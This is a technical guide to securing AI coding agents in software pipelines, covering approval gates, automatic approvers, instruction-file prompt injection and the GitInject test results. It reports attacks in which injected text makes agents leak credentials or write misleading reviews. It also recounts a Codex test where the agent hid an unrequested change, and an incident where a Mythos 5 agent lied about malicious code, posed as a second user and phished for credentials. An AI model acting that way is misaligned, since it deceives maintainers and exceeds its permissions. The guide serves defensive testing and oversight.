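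A release approval should likewise apply to one exact version. A GitHub workflow run is tied to a particular commit, but a job that fetches the newest code or installs the latest dependencies when it resumes may publish something the approver never saw. The library avoids this by requiring approval for the job that uploads the finished package.

The people proposing a change also mustn't be able to remove the approval step. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a repository's settings can't make Claude Code bypass its permission checks or switch on auto mode, in which a model approves commands. But if a repository requests auto mode, Claude Code ignores the request and uses its built-in default instead of the user's own setting. Since version 2.1.283, that default is auto mode in interactive terminal sessions, so a repository could apparently still replace a user's choice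 of manual prompts with auto mode. A team that wants manual prompts should set the mode with the command-line flag, which takes precedence over settings files.

### Why approvals fail

People stop reading prompts that are almost always harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most commands deserve approval. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. They may have preferred a different approach, but people probably also think harder about one large question than about the fiftieth small one.

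Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

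The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic check. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

Developers also switch approval prompts off, and may soon do so if the prompts constantly interrupt them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or turned off prompts for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

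Even an attentive approver can be misled, because the command an agent displays may not reveal what will run. Security researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) warned of this in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes their demonstration, in which an agent followed ordinary setup instructions in a repository that contained no malicious code. The harmful instructions arrived from outside only during setup, so neither a reviewer nor a scanner could have found them by reading the repository.

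0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute. A harness can do part of this by displaying the scripts that a command calls, but it can't display instructions that a server hasn't sent yet. In those cases it is better to run the command in a sandbox without network access, which also makes the approval prompt unnecessary.

Summaries can mislead approvers too. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports a test in which a compromised dependency planted an instruction file for OpenAI's Codex. Codex made an unrequested change and left it out of the pull request's description. It also added a comment asking other AI tools not to mention the change. An approver who relied on the description, or on an AI summary of the code, could have approved the change without knowing about it.

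OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't add much risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and NVIDIA agrees that the attacker must already be able to run code. But the difference matters to an approver, because the dependency's code may run only in a temporary build environment, while the agent's change can end up in the product under an innocent-looking title.

The platform should calculate the full difference between the old and new versions from the files themselves and show it to the approver. The agent's summary can help her navigate the change, but she shouldn't base her approval on it. NVIDIA also points out that Codex can load instruction files from any folder. Because the library's check allows the agent to change files in `src/`, the check should reject a new instruction file there as well as at the top of the repository.

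### How much people can review

Showing the full diff helps only if somebody has time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
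|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Total pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times |
| Developers acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The 2.09 figure covers the 564 developers with at least three active months and includes growth that AI may not have caused. The study's main estimate of the gain associated with AI is a smaller 1.46 times. Reviewers still had to handle the growth whatever its cause, and the load on each roughly doubled.

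Careful reviewing hardly grew. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. But if people can only do so much careful reviewing, adding more approval gates will mostly lead to more silent approvals.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed steady, and pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, which doesn't suggest that reviewers were approving them without careful review. However, the reversal rate wouldn't reflect a well-hidden backdoor, because developers wouldn't know to reverse the change.

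This company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and a public target, so it is probably an extreme case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined a wider sample of 224 organizations and found that people continued to review about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. Review comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request.

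### Weekly hours for the example library

Suppose the library's maintainers assign ten of its 100 weekly issues to the code-writing agent. Each assigned issue leads to one pull request, adding ten a week to the 40 from outsiders. Each would also trigger 30 prompts asking a person to approve a command. The ten assignments, the 30 prompts and all the times below are assumptions.

The maintainers compare two arrangements. In the first, they approve every piece of outside work before an AI tool reads it, as well as every command, merge and release. In the second, they read an issue before assigning it to the code-writing agent, then approve only merges and the release.

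| Gate | Minutes per decision (assumed) | Gates everywhere: decisions | Gates everywhere: hours | Fewer gates: decisions | Fewer gates: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an AI tool reads outside work | 3 | 140 | 7.0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Before a command | 1 | 300 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before merge | 20 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Before release | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 491 | 29.2 | 61 | 17.7 |

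The first arrangement takes 11.5 extra hours and adds very little protection. Most of that time goes on reading issues before they reach a triager that can only choose one of four labels, and on approving commands in a container that has no network access or credentials. The maintainers therefore choose the second arrangement. It would be a poor choice if the triager had a shell and a token with write access, but removing the shell would then be better than reading a hundred issues a week.

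Merge review takes most of the time in both arrangements, so extra pull requests add the most work there. If the number of pull requests doubled, the maintainers would need about 33 hours a week for merges, or would have to cut each review to ten minutes. They can limit the agent's share by assigning it fewer issues. He and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. For example, the library could shorten its reviews of changes to `docs/` and spend the time saved on code that handles passwords.

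### Automatic approvers

An automatic approver is a second model that answers permission requests in a person's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, it works roughly like this:

1. The harness permits read-only tools, edits inside the project and commands that match the user's narrower rules, without consulting the approver.
2. For any other action, the approver gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and errs toward blocking.
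3. If that verdict is to block, the approver considers the action again, this time with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there.

Anthropic shows the approver only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's explanations can't persuade it and it never sees hostile text in files the agent has read. Codex has a similar feature that acts only when a command needs to cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this feature changes who reviews the request but grants no new permissions.

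The developers have published several error rates. The Codex figures come from OpenAI. Those for wrongly allowed actions come from *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), which repeats OpenAI's results.

| Approver | Test | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | |
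| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands from the 1,053 testers' sessions | 11% | |
| Claude Code | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox | | Up to 0.9% |
| Codex | Artificial actions that overstep the task | 9.7% | |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | |

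The 17% is the most relevant of these for everyday use because it comes from actions in real sessions, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. The second look cuts the rate of wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the rate of wrongly allowed actions in the real-session set from 6.6% to 17%.

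The case for automatic approvers is that routine prompts perform much worse. In Anthropic's experiment, the approver blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the approver alone. That gain of about half a percentage point would have meant interrupting everyone with prompts throughout the session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

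Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against its latest models was 0.09%, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. The test is a reason for caution about OpenAI's 0.7%, since 5.83% of the attempts succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model with Codex's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

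An independent test gave a far worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich gave Claude Code requests such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs, and varied how specific and how risky they were. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8%). Many of the requests were deliberately ambiguous, which tests the approver's known weakness in judging consent, and the approver doesn't review edits inside the project. The 81% therefore doesn't predict the failure rate in ordinary work, but it does show that a vague instruction can leave the user with little protection.

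Automatic approvers are a reasonable replacement for human approval of routine prompts, but a poor one at the merge and release gates. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The approver also treats the user's messages as evidence of consent, so if a pipeline workflow pastes a stranger's issue into the prompt, the stranger's request may look like the user's own. The library's code-writing agent doesn't need an approver because its container already blocks the actions an approver would have to judge.

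### A merge gate that held

In July 2026, people stopped a malicious change that an AI agent was trying to get approved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given agents a hard cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, and the maintainer rejected it.

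SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, helped the maintainer by noticing the malicious code in a pull request to a network scanner called myNetwork and posting a warning. The agent altered the code, claimed the harmful part was left over from private testing and kept pressing for a merge. It then used a second account to pose as a satisfied user who had reviewed the change.

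Demir began to doubt himself, so he ran the code in a sandbox and used Claude to help evaluate it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer closed the pull request. Demir told Reuters he had assumed he was dealing with a human because the account was clearly lying, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*.

The merge gate worked because the maintainer made the decision and had independent evidence about what the code did. The second account's favorable review could not authorize the merge, which is the advantage of requiring approval from named reviewers. The agent's edits also show why an approval should lapse when a change is edited, since a maintainer could otherwise approve one version and merge another. AISI nevertheless describes the margin in several of these cases as narrow, because it depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier. Nobody knows whether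 the maintainer would have found the code without Demir's warning.

The agent had also sent phishing emails to two developers to get GitHub credentials so it could merge the change itself. With a maintainer's stolen account, it could have passed a gate that requires only one approval. Requiring a second reviewer would have made that harder, but many small projects have only one maintainer.

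## Testing the guardrails and monitoring them in use

The maintainer in the Mythos 5 case had help from a student who happened to notice the malicious code. Maintainers can't count on that, but they can look for weaknesses by attacking a disposable copy of their repository. Reading the settings isn't enough, because a control may not work as its name suggests. Gemini CLI's command list, for example, permitted any command in one mode until Google fixed it.

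The test procedure has five steps:

1. Scan the workflow files for known mistakes.
2. Build a disposable copy of the repository with the same settings and no real secrets.
3. Send it harmless test cases from an account without special access.
4. Check what actually changed in the repository, whatever the agent reports.
5. Delete the copy, and repeat the procedure after any change of model, harness or workflow.

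Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) classes a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted content and also has secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate externally. Teams with many workflows should test these first.

### What workflow scanners check

Maintainers can run a workflow scanner on every change to a workflow file. The compiler in GitHub Agentic Workflows can run three: actionlint, zizmor and poutine. The table draws on actionlint (2026), zizmor's *Audit Rules*, and *Stop Letting AI Ship Time Bombs* and *poutine* (2025), both from poutine's maker, BoostSecurity. The last row covers CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis engine, which GitHub extended to trace outside text through a workflow.

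| Scanner | What it checks |
|---|---|
| actionlint | Syntax, data types and component inputs; errors in embedded scripts; script injection; passwords written into the file |
| zizmor | Credentials left on disk by checkout; risky triggers; broad permissions; script injection; caches in release workflows; components not fixed to an exact version |
| poutine | Jobs that run untrusted code; injection; default permissions on risky triggers; unsafe automatic merging; components with known flaws. It also reads GitLab pipelines |
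| CodeQL | Whether text from outsiders can reach a dangerous operation, including through intermediate steps |

Two newer GitHub features have similar names but check different things. Code scanning for AI applications, introduced in October 2026, examines the code of programs that use AI, so it doesn't replace a workflow scanner. *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) announced a preview in which an AI engine looks for security problems in proposed changes. The preview requires a Copilot license and uses the organization's AI credits. It also depends on CodeQL's default analysis, so a team that switches CodeQL off loses the AI detections too.

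Zizmor warns about some choices that the hypothetical library's maintainers made deliberately, such as running the reviewer on `pull_request_target`. According to its documentation, this trigger can be unsafe even if the job never runs the pull request's code, contrary to common advice. An attacker may still be able to run code indirectly, for example by controlling an environment variable or an argument to an ordinary command. The library's reviewer avoids these routes by saving the edits to a file that only its own program reads. But a small change to the workflow could open one, so the maintainers should reread the warning whenever somebody changes the workflow.

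Maintainers can suppress a zizmor warning with a comment in the workflow, preferably one that gives the reason. An outsider's pull request could also add such a comment next to a dangerous change. According to zizmor's *Release Notes*, version 1.25.0 added an option that ignores these comments and reports everything. Maintainers should use it when they scan outside contributions.

A clean scan may also mean that the scanner couldn't read a file. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) describes running zizmor on a large collection of workflows and finding valid files that it crashed on or couldn't interpret. Developers have fixed those faults, but by default zizmor still only warns about a file it can't parse. A strict option makes the scan fail instead. Maintainers can check their setup by adding a deliberately flawed workflow to the disposable copy and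 confirming that the scan rejects it.

The scanner needs limited access too. Version 1.27.0 of zizmor wrote any GitHub credentials it received to its logs. Version 1.28.0 fixed this fault, but a read-only token would have limited the damage.

None of zizmor's rules deals with AI agents or instruction files. TaintAWI, the research tool described earlier, covers part of this gap by following a model's answer into later scripts. Trail of Bits' *Agentic Actions Auditor* is a Claude Code plugin that guides the model through an audit of AI workflows, including agents hidden in components that a workflow calls. Since a model does the analysis, a person should check its findings, and a report without findings is only weak evidence that a workflow is safe.

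Scanners also can't read most of the settings that GitHub stores outside the workflow files. If a job names an environment, zizmor treats the job's secrets as coming from that environment. It can't detect a second copy of the registry password among the repository's general secrets, where other jobs could use it. Maintainers have to check the settings page or test the real behavior.

### Running harmless tests in a disposable copy

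The library's maintainers create the copy under a separate account and push the current files to it. They then recreate the branch rules, environments and workflow permissions by hand, because pushing the files doesn't copy these settings. They give every secret an invented value except the model key, which they replace with a new key that has a low spending limit.

The test cases should come from a fork, through an account without write access. Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow that repairs failing tests, using both the repository owner's account and an outsider's. When they used the owner's account, hostile text in a test's error message led the agent to move a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they used the outsider's account, the workflow never started, because GitHub omits a detail about forks that the workflow's condition needed. Anyone who had tested only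 as the owner would have reported a serious flaw that any stranger could exploit, when an attacker actually needed push access.

A test of the whole tool can also hide a broken control. If the model refuses a hostile request, the maintainers learn nothing about the sandbox that should have stopped it from carrying the request out. They should therefore test preventive controls with a short script that attempts the forbidden action in the agent's place. The library's tests include both kinds:

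| Control | Harmless test | Evidence that it held |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of labels | A script supplies a label that isn't on the list | The issue has no new label |
| Instruction file from the default branch | A fork adds an instruction file that asks for a marker word in every review | The marker is missing from the comment, and the harness loaded the default branch's file |
| No network in the container | A script tries to contact the maintainers' test server | The server received nothing |
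| Rules for proposed edits | A prepared patch changes a comment in a workflow file | GitHub has no new branch |
| Protected default branch | A job with `contents: write` tries to push an empty commit | The branch's history is unchanged |
| Restricted release environment | A job on another branch names the environment | The job didn't run or receive the secret |
| Release without a cache | An earlier workflow saves a marker file in the cache | The marker is missing from the release job's files |

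The evidence comes from GitHub's records, the files and the test server, because an agent may report that it refused a request it carried out, or may leave a change out of its summary, as Codex did in NVIDIA's test. The maintainers also give each tool a few ordinary tasks, since a tool that does nothing would pass every security test.

They repeat the tests after an update to the model, harness or workflow, and once a month. The monthly run can catch changes that nobody at the library made, such as a vendor pointing a model's name at a newer version.

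### GitInject's live attacks

Isbarov and colleagues automated this kind of procedure in GitInject, which they published in June 2026 and later revised. For each run, the program creates a new GitHub repository, installs a real AI workflow, inserts the attack text and triggers the workflow. It then checks the result and deletes the repository. The researchers attacked only repositories they owned, and paid for the model use themselves.

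For most attacks, GitInject checks what changed on GitHub, for example whether a credential appeared in a comment. Hostile text can't influence this check. Attacks that mislead a review are harder to measure because they succeed when a warning is missing. For those attacks, a Gemini model judged the review against written criteria, and the researchers read every verdict.

They tested eleven attacks on GitHub workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. The table counts a combination as successful if the attack worked against at least one of the models tested.

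| Attacker's aim | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Make a review miss a flaw | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 5 of 6 |
| List private repositories | 0 of 1 | Not tested | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Run up model charges | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |

The four tools ran different models and faced different attacks, so the table isn't a ranking of them. The researchers told the providers about the flaws they had confirmed, so some of these attacks may no longer work.

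### The same request in a pull request and an instruction file

GitInject's most useful result comes from delivering the same attacker's request in two ways, in the description of a pull request and in an instruction file that the pull request adds. The table shows how many attacks worked against each model. Its middle column also includes attacks through issues and leaves out the attack that runs up charges.

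| Model | Pull request or issue text | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

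Six of the nine models refused every request in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven followed the requests in both instruction files. In ten of the 14 direct comparisons from those seven models, a request that failed in the pull request's description worked in the instruction file. In the other four, it worked in both places.

The difference arises largely because the harness loads the instruction file as trusted guidance. Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions doesn't help with text it receives under the owners' authority.

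Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their developers, resisted both files. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini in the study, followed the instructions in both. Switching models could therefore expose a team to this attack or protect it, even if its workflow stays the same. The study can't explain why some models resisted, and two attacks per model are too few to establish that newer models are more resistant. It also doesn't cover later models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

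The result doesn't seem to depend on the attacks' exact wording. The researchers had a model rephrase each of two attacks ten times for each delivery route, then ran each version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 attacks in instruction files succeeded, and all 20 in pull request descriptions failed.

An agent's resistance to attack can also depend on the platform. When the researchers ran the same two attacks against Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, requests placed in instruction files worked in every run on both. On GitLab, as on GitHub, the agent resisted requests in the pull request text. But on Hugging Face, a request in that text to leak a token worked in all five runs, and a request for a misleading review worked in one of five. A team that moves its agent to another platform can't assume that its old test results still apply.

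### Why the simulators missed live attacks

It would be cheaper to test an agent in a simulator than in live runs. A simulator intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In 14 of these combinations, the attack worked on GitHub.

| Simulator | Working attacks it missed | Blocked attacks it wrongly predicted would work | Overall agreement with GitHub |
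|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The simulators missed these attacks because they don't reproduce what is on a real runner. For example, GitHub's checkout action can leave a working token on the disk. A hijacked agent that looks for the token can find it on GitHub but not in the simulator, which then records a failed attack. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it doesn't enforce the sandbox and network rules that block some attacks on the real runner.

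The agreement figures are misleading, since a program that always predicted failure would also score 79.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the simulators, since they weren't built for pipelines. They are still useful for quick experiments with a model's behavior, but maintainers should run the final test on the platform they use.

### Which defenses stopped the attacks

The researchers then tried several defenses against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four of the nine steal credentials, four make a review miss a flaw, and one runs up charges. They also gave the tools five ordinary review tasks to measure how much each defense interferes with normal reviews.

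| Defense | Attacks remaining (of 9) | Benign tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| No stored checkout credentials | 6 | 5 |
| Tool restriction | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction files removed | 3 | 4 |
| Author filter | 0 | 4 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 | 4 |
| The three cheap measures together | 2 | 4 |
| The three cheap measures and the author filter | 0 | 3 |

The first three defenses in the table take little effort to adopt. Keeping checkout credentials off the disk needs one line in the workflow file and had no drawbacks in these tests, so every project should do it unless a later step needs the token. It doesn't stop one of the credential thefts, because the model's key is in the harness's memory, which the checkout setting doesn't affect.

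Restricting tools stopped all four thefts by removing the commands the agent had used. It also made one benign task fail, because that task needed a shell. The attacks on the reviewer's judgment all still worked, since the agent needs no tool to leave a warning out of its comment.

Removing instruction files stopped six attacks, but not the three that use the pull request's description. The researchers removed every Markdown file from the checkout, which also hides legitimate changes to documentation. The list of files to remove can also grow with each release. For example, Gemini CLI can load commands from another file format, though the researchers did not test that route. Loading instructions only from the default branch addresses the cause more directly and keeps the documentation available for review.

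Two attacks remained possible with all three measures in place. One runs up charges, and the other uses the pull request's description to persuade the reviewer not to report a flaw. The library's reviewer has equivalents of all three measures, so it probably faces the same two risks. Its maintainers can reduce the second risk through their choice of model, since that attack worked against GPT-4o mini and both Gemini Flash models but failed against the other six.

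The author filter's perfect score mostly reflects the choice of tests. All nine attacks came from accounts outside the trusted list, so the filter refused to run the tool. It wouldn't stop a hostile instruction file that somebody had already merged.

Advisory-only permissions stopped none of the nine. They prevent the agent from merging a change, but a hijacked agent can still leak a credential in a comment or leave a serious flaw out of its review. A maintainer who relies on that review may then approve the change herself, so she needs other evidence, such as her own reading of the edits.

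### How many clean runs are enough

GitInject's five runs of each attack against each model are too few to rule out a high success rate. If an attack fails in all *n* independent runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown success rate, is

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, which is the 43.4% mentioned earlier. To bring the bound down to 5%, the number of runs has to be 19 × 3.84, or about 73.

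| Clean runs | Success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43.4% |
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 73 | 5.0% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

A live run typically takes one or two minutes, according to Isbarov and colleagues, so 73 runs take about one to two and a half hours. That is practical for the few attacks that would do the most damage. But a 5% success rate gives an attacker who tries 20 times about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The bound also applies only to the text and configuration that the maintainers tested, and a different request could succeed more often.

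Maintainers can save time by repeating tests only for behavior that depends on the model. A script in a container without a network connection should fail to connect every time, so one clear test after each change gives maintainers most of the information they need. Where the worst possible result would be unacceptable, they should add a control that doesn't depend on the model, such as this one, instead of spending the time on hundreds of model runs.

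### Monitoring the tools in use

Tests cover the attacks that somebody thought of, so maintainers also need records of what happens in real runs. They should keep a log at every boundary that the agent's input or output crosses:

| Boundary | What to log | What should raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The account, the event and the exact text | One account starting many runs in a short time |
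| Harness | Model and harness versions, instruction files and tool calls | An instruction file from outside the default branch |
| Network proxy | Permitted and refused connections | A refused connection to an unfamiliar address |
| Model proxy | Requests and cost for each run | A run that costs far more than usual |
| Write job | Accepted and rejected requests | A rejected edit to a protected file |
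| Repository and registry | Pushes, tags, new credentials and published versions | A release without a matching release run |

The last alert would probably have caught the unauthorized Cline release within minutes. Logs should go to a separate system that the agent's job can't edit. They should also stay private where possible, because they may contain secrets, and an attacker can learn from a detailed log which control stopped the last attempt.

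Refused connections are a useful signal because an agent with a fixed task should contact few addresses. The firewall in GitHub Agentic Workflows logs this traffic. Many refusals will be harmless, such as those caused by a program checking for updates, so the maintainers should first learn which refusals occur in normal runs and then alert on new addresses. The library's code-writing agent runs in a container with no network, so a failed connection may leave no record outside the container. The agent's maintainers have to rely on the harness's log of commands and on requests that the model proxy refuses.

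A decoy credential can reveal a theft that the other logs miss. It looks like a real key but grants no access, and any attempt to use it alerts the maintainers. They could place a decoy registry token in the agent's container, where no legitimate program needs it. They can also search public comments for its exact text, though that search would miss the token if the agent encoded it. An alert from a decoy is strong evidence of a break-in, but the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because a thief may take only the real credentials or wait weeks before trying the decoy.

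Spending limits cap the losses from an attack that needs no credentials. Isbarov and colleagues filled a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asked for a very long answer. Each request cost the repository's owner $1.11 if the model complied and $0.32 if it refused. A hundred requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111 and use about 400 minutes of runner time, while the attacker would pay nothing. Claude Code Action adds to the cost of each request by resending the whole conversation at every step.

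The library's maintainers can reject overlong text before it reaches the model, set a limit for each run and cap the daily total. They should also limit how many runs each outside account can start. Otherwise, one attacker could use up the daily budget and leave honest contributors without a reviewer.

Repeated failures should also trigger an alert. The researchers suggest that an attacker might get a project's model key suspended by submitting material that the provider forbids, though for legal and ethical reasons they didn't test this. The reviews would then stop with errors that look like an ordinary outage. Using a separate key for each workflow would keep the other tools running.

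### Responding to a suspected compromise

An alert helps only if somebody knows what to do next, so the library's maintainers write down this order in advance:

1. Stop the workflow. They disable it, cancel its running and waiting jobs, and pause the weekly release. If they replaced the credentials first, the hijacked workflow might simply receive the new ones. They also save the logs, the text that started the run and a list of the caches before anyone deletes them.
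2. Revoke credentials. The map of what each workflow can reach tells them which ones the job could have exposed, including through other workflows. They revoke the old credentials, test that each one no longer works and only then issue new ones. They also look for anything the attacker may have created to get back in, such as a new access token or an extra collaborator.
3. Clear caches. They delete every cache that the workflow could have altered, along with saved artifacts and any memory the agent keeps between runs. If they use their own machines as runners, they rebuild them. An attacker with a working credential could contaminate a clean cache again, so this comes after revocation.
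4. Check releases. They list every version published since the first suspicious run and look for the release run that produced it. They compare each package with a fresh build from reviewed code, and check whether any version tag has moved.

The order assumes that nobody yet knows whether users are at risk. If the maintainers find a malicious version in the registry, one of them should withdraw it and warn users immediately while another continues with the credentials. A project with a single maintainer should stop the workflow and revoke the publishing credential before withdrawing the package, because the attacker could otherwise publish another malicious version.

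Before they switch the workflow back on, the maintainers fix the control that failed and add a harmless version of the attack to their tests. They then run all the tests in a new disposable copy, since the fix may have broken something else.
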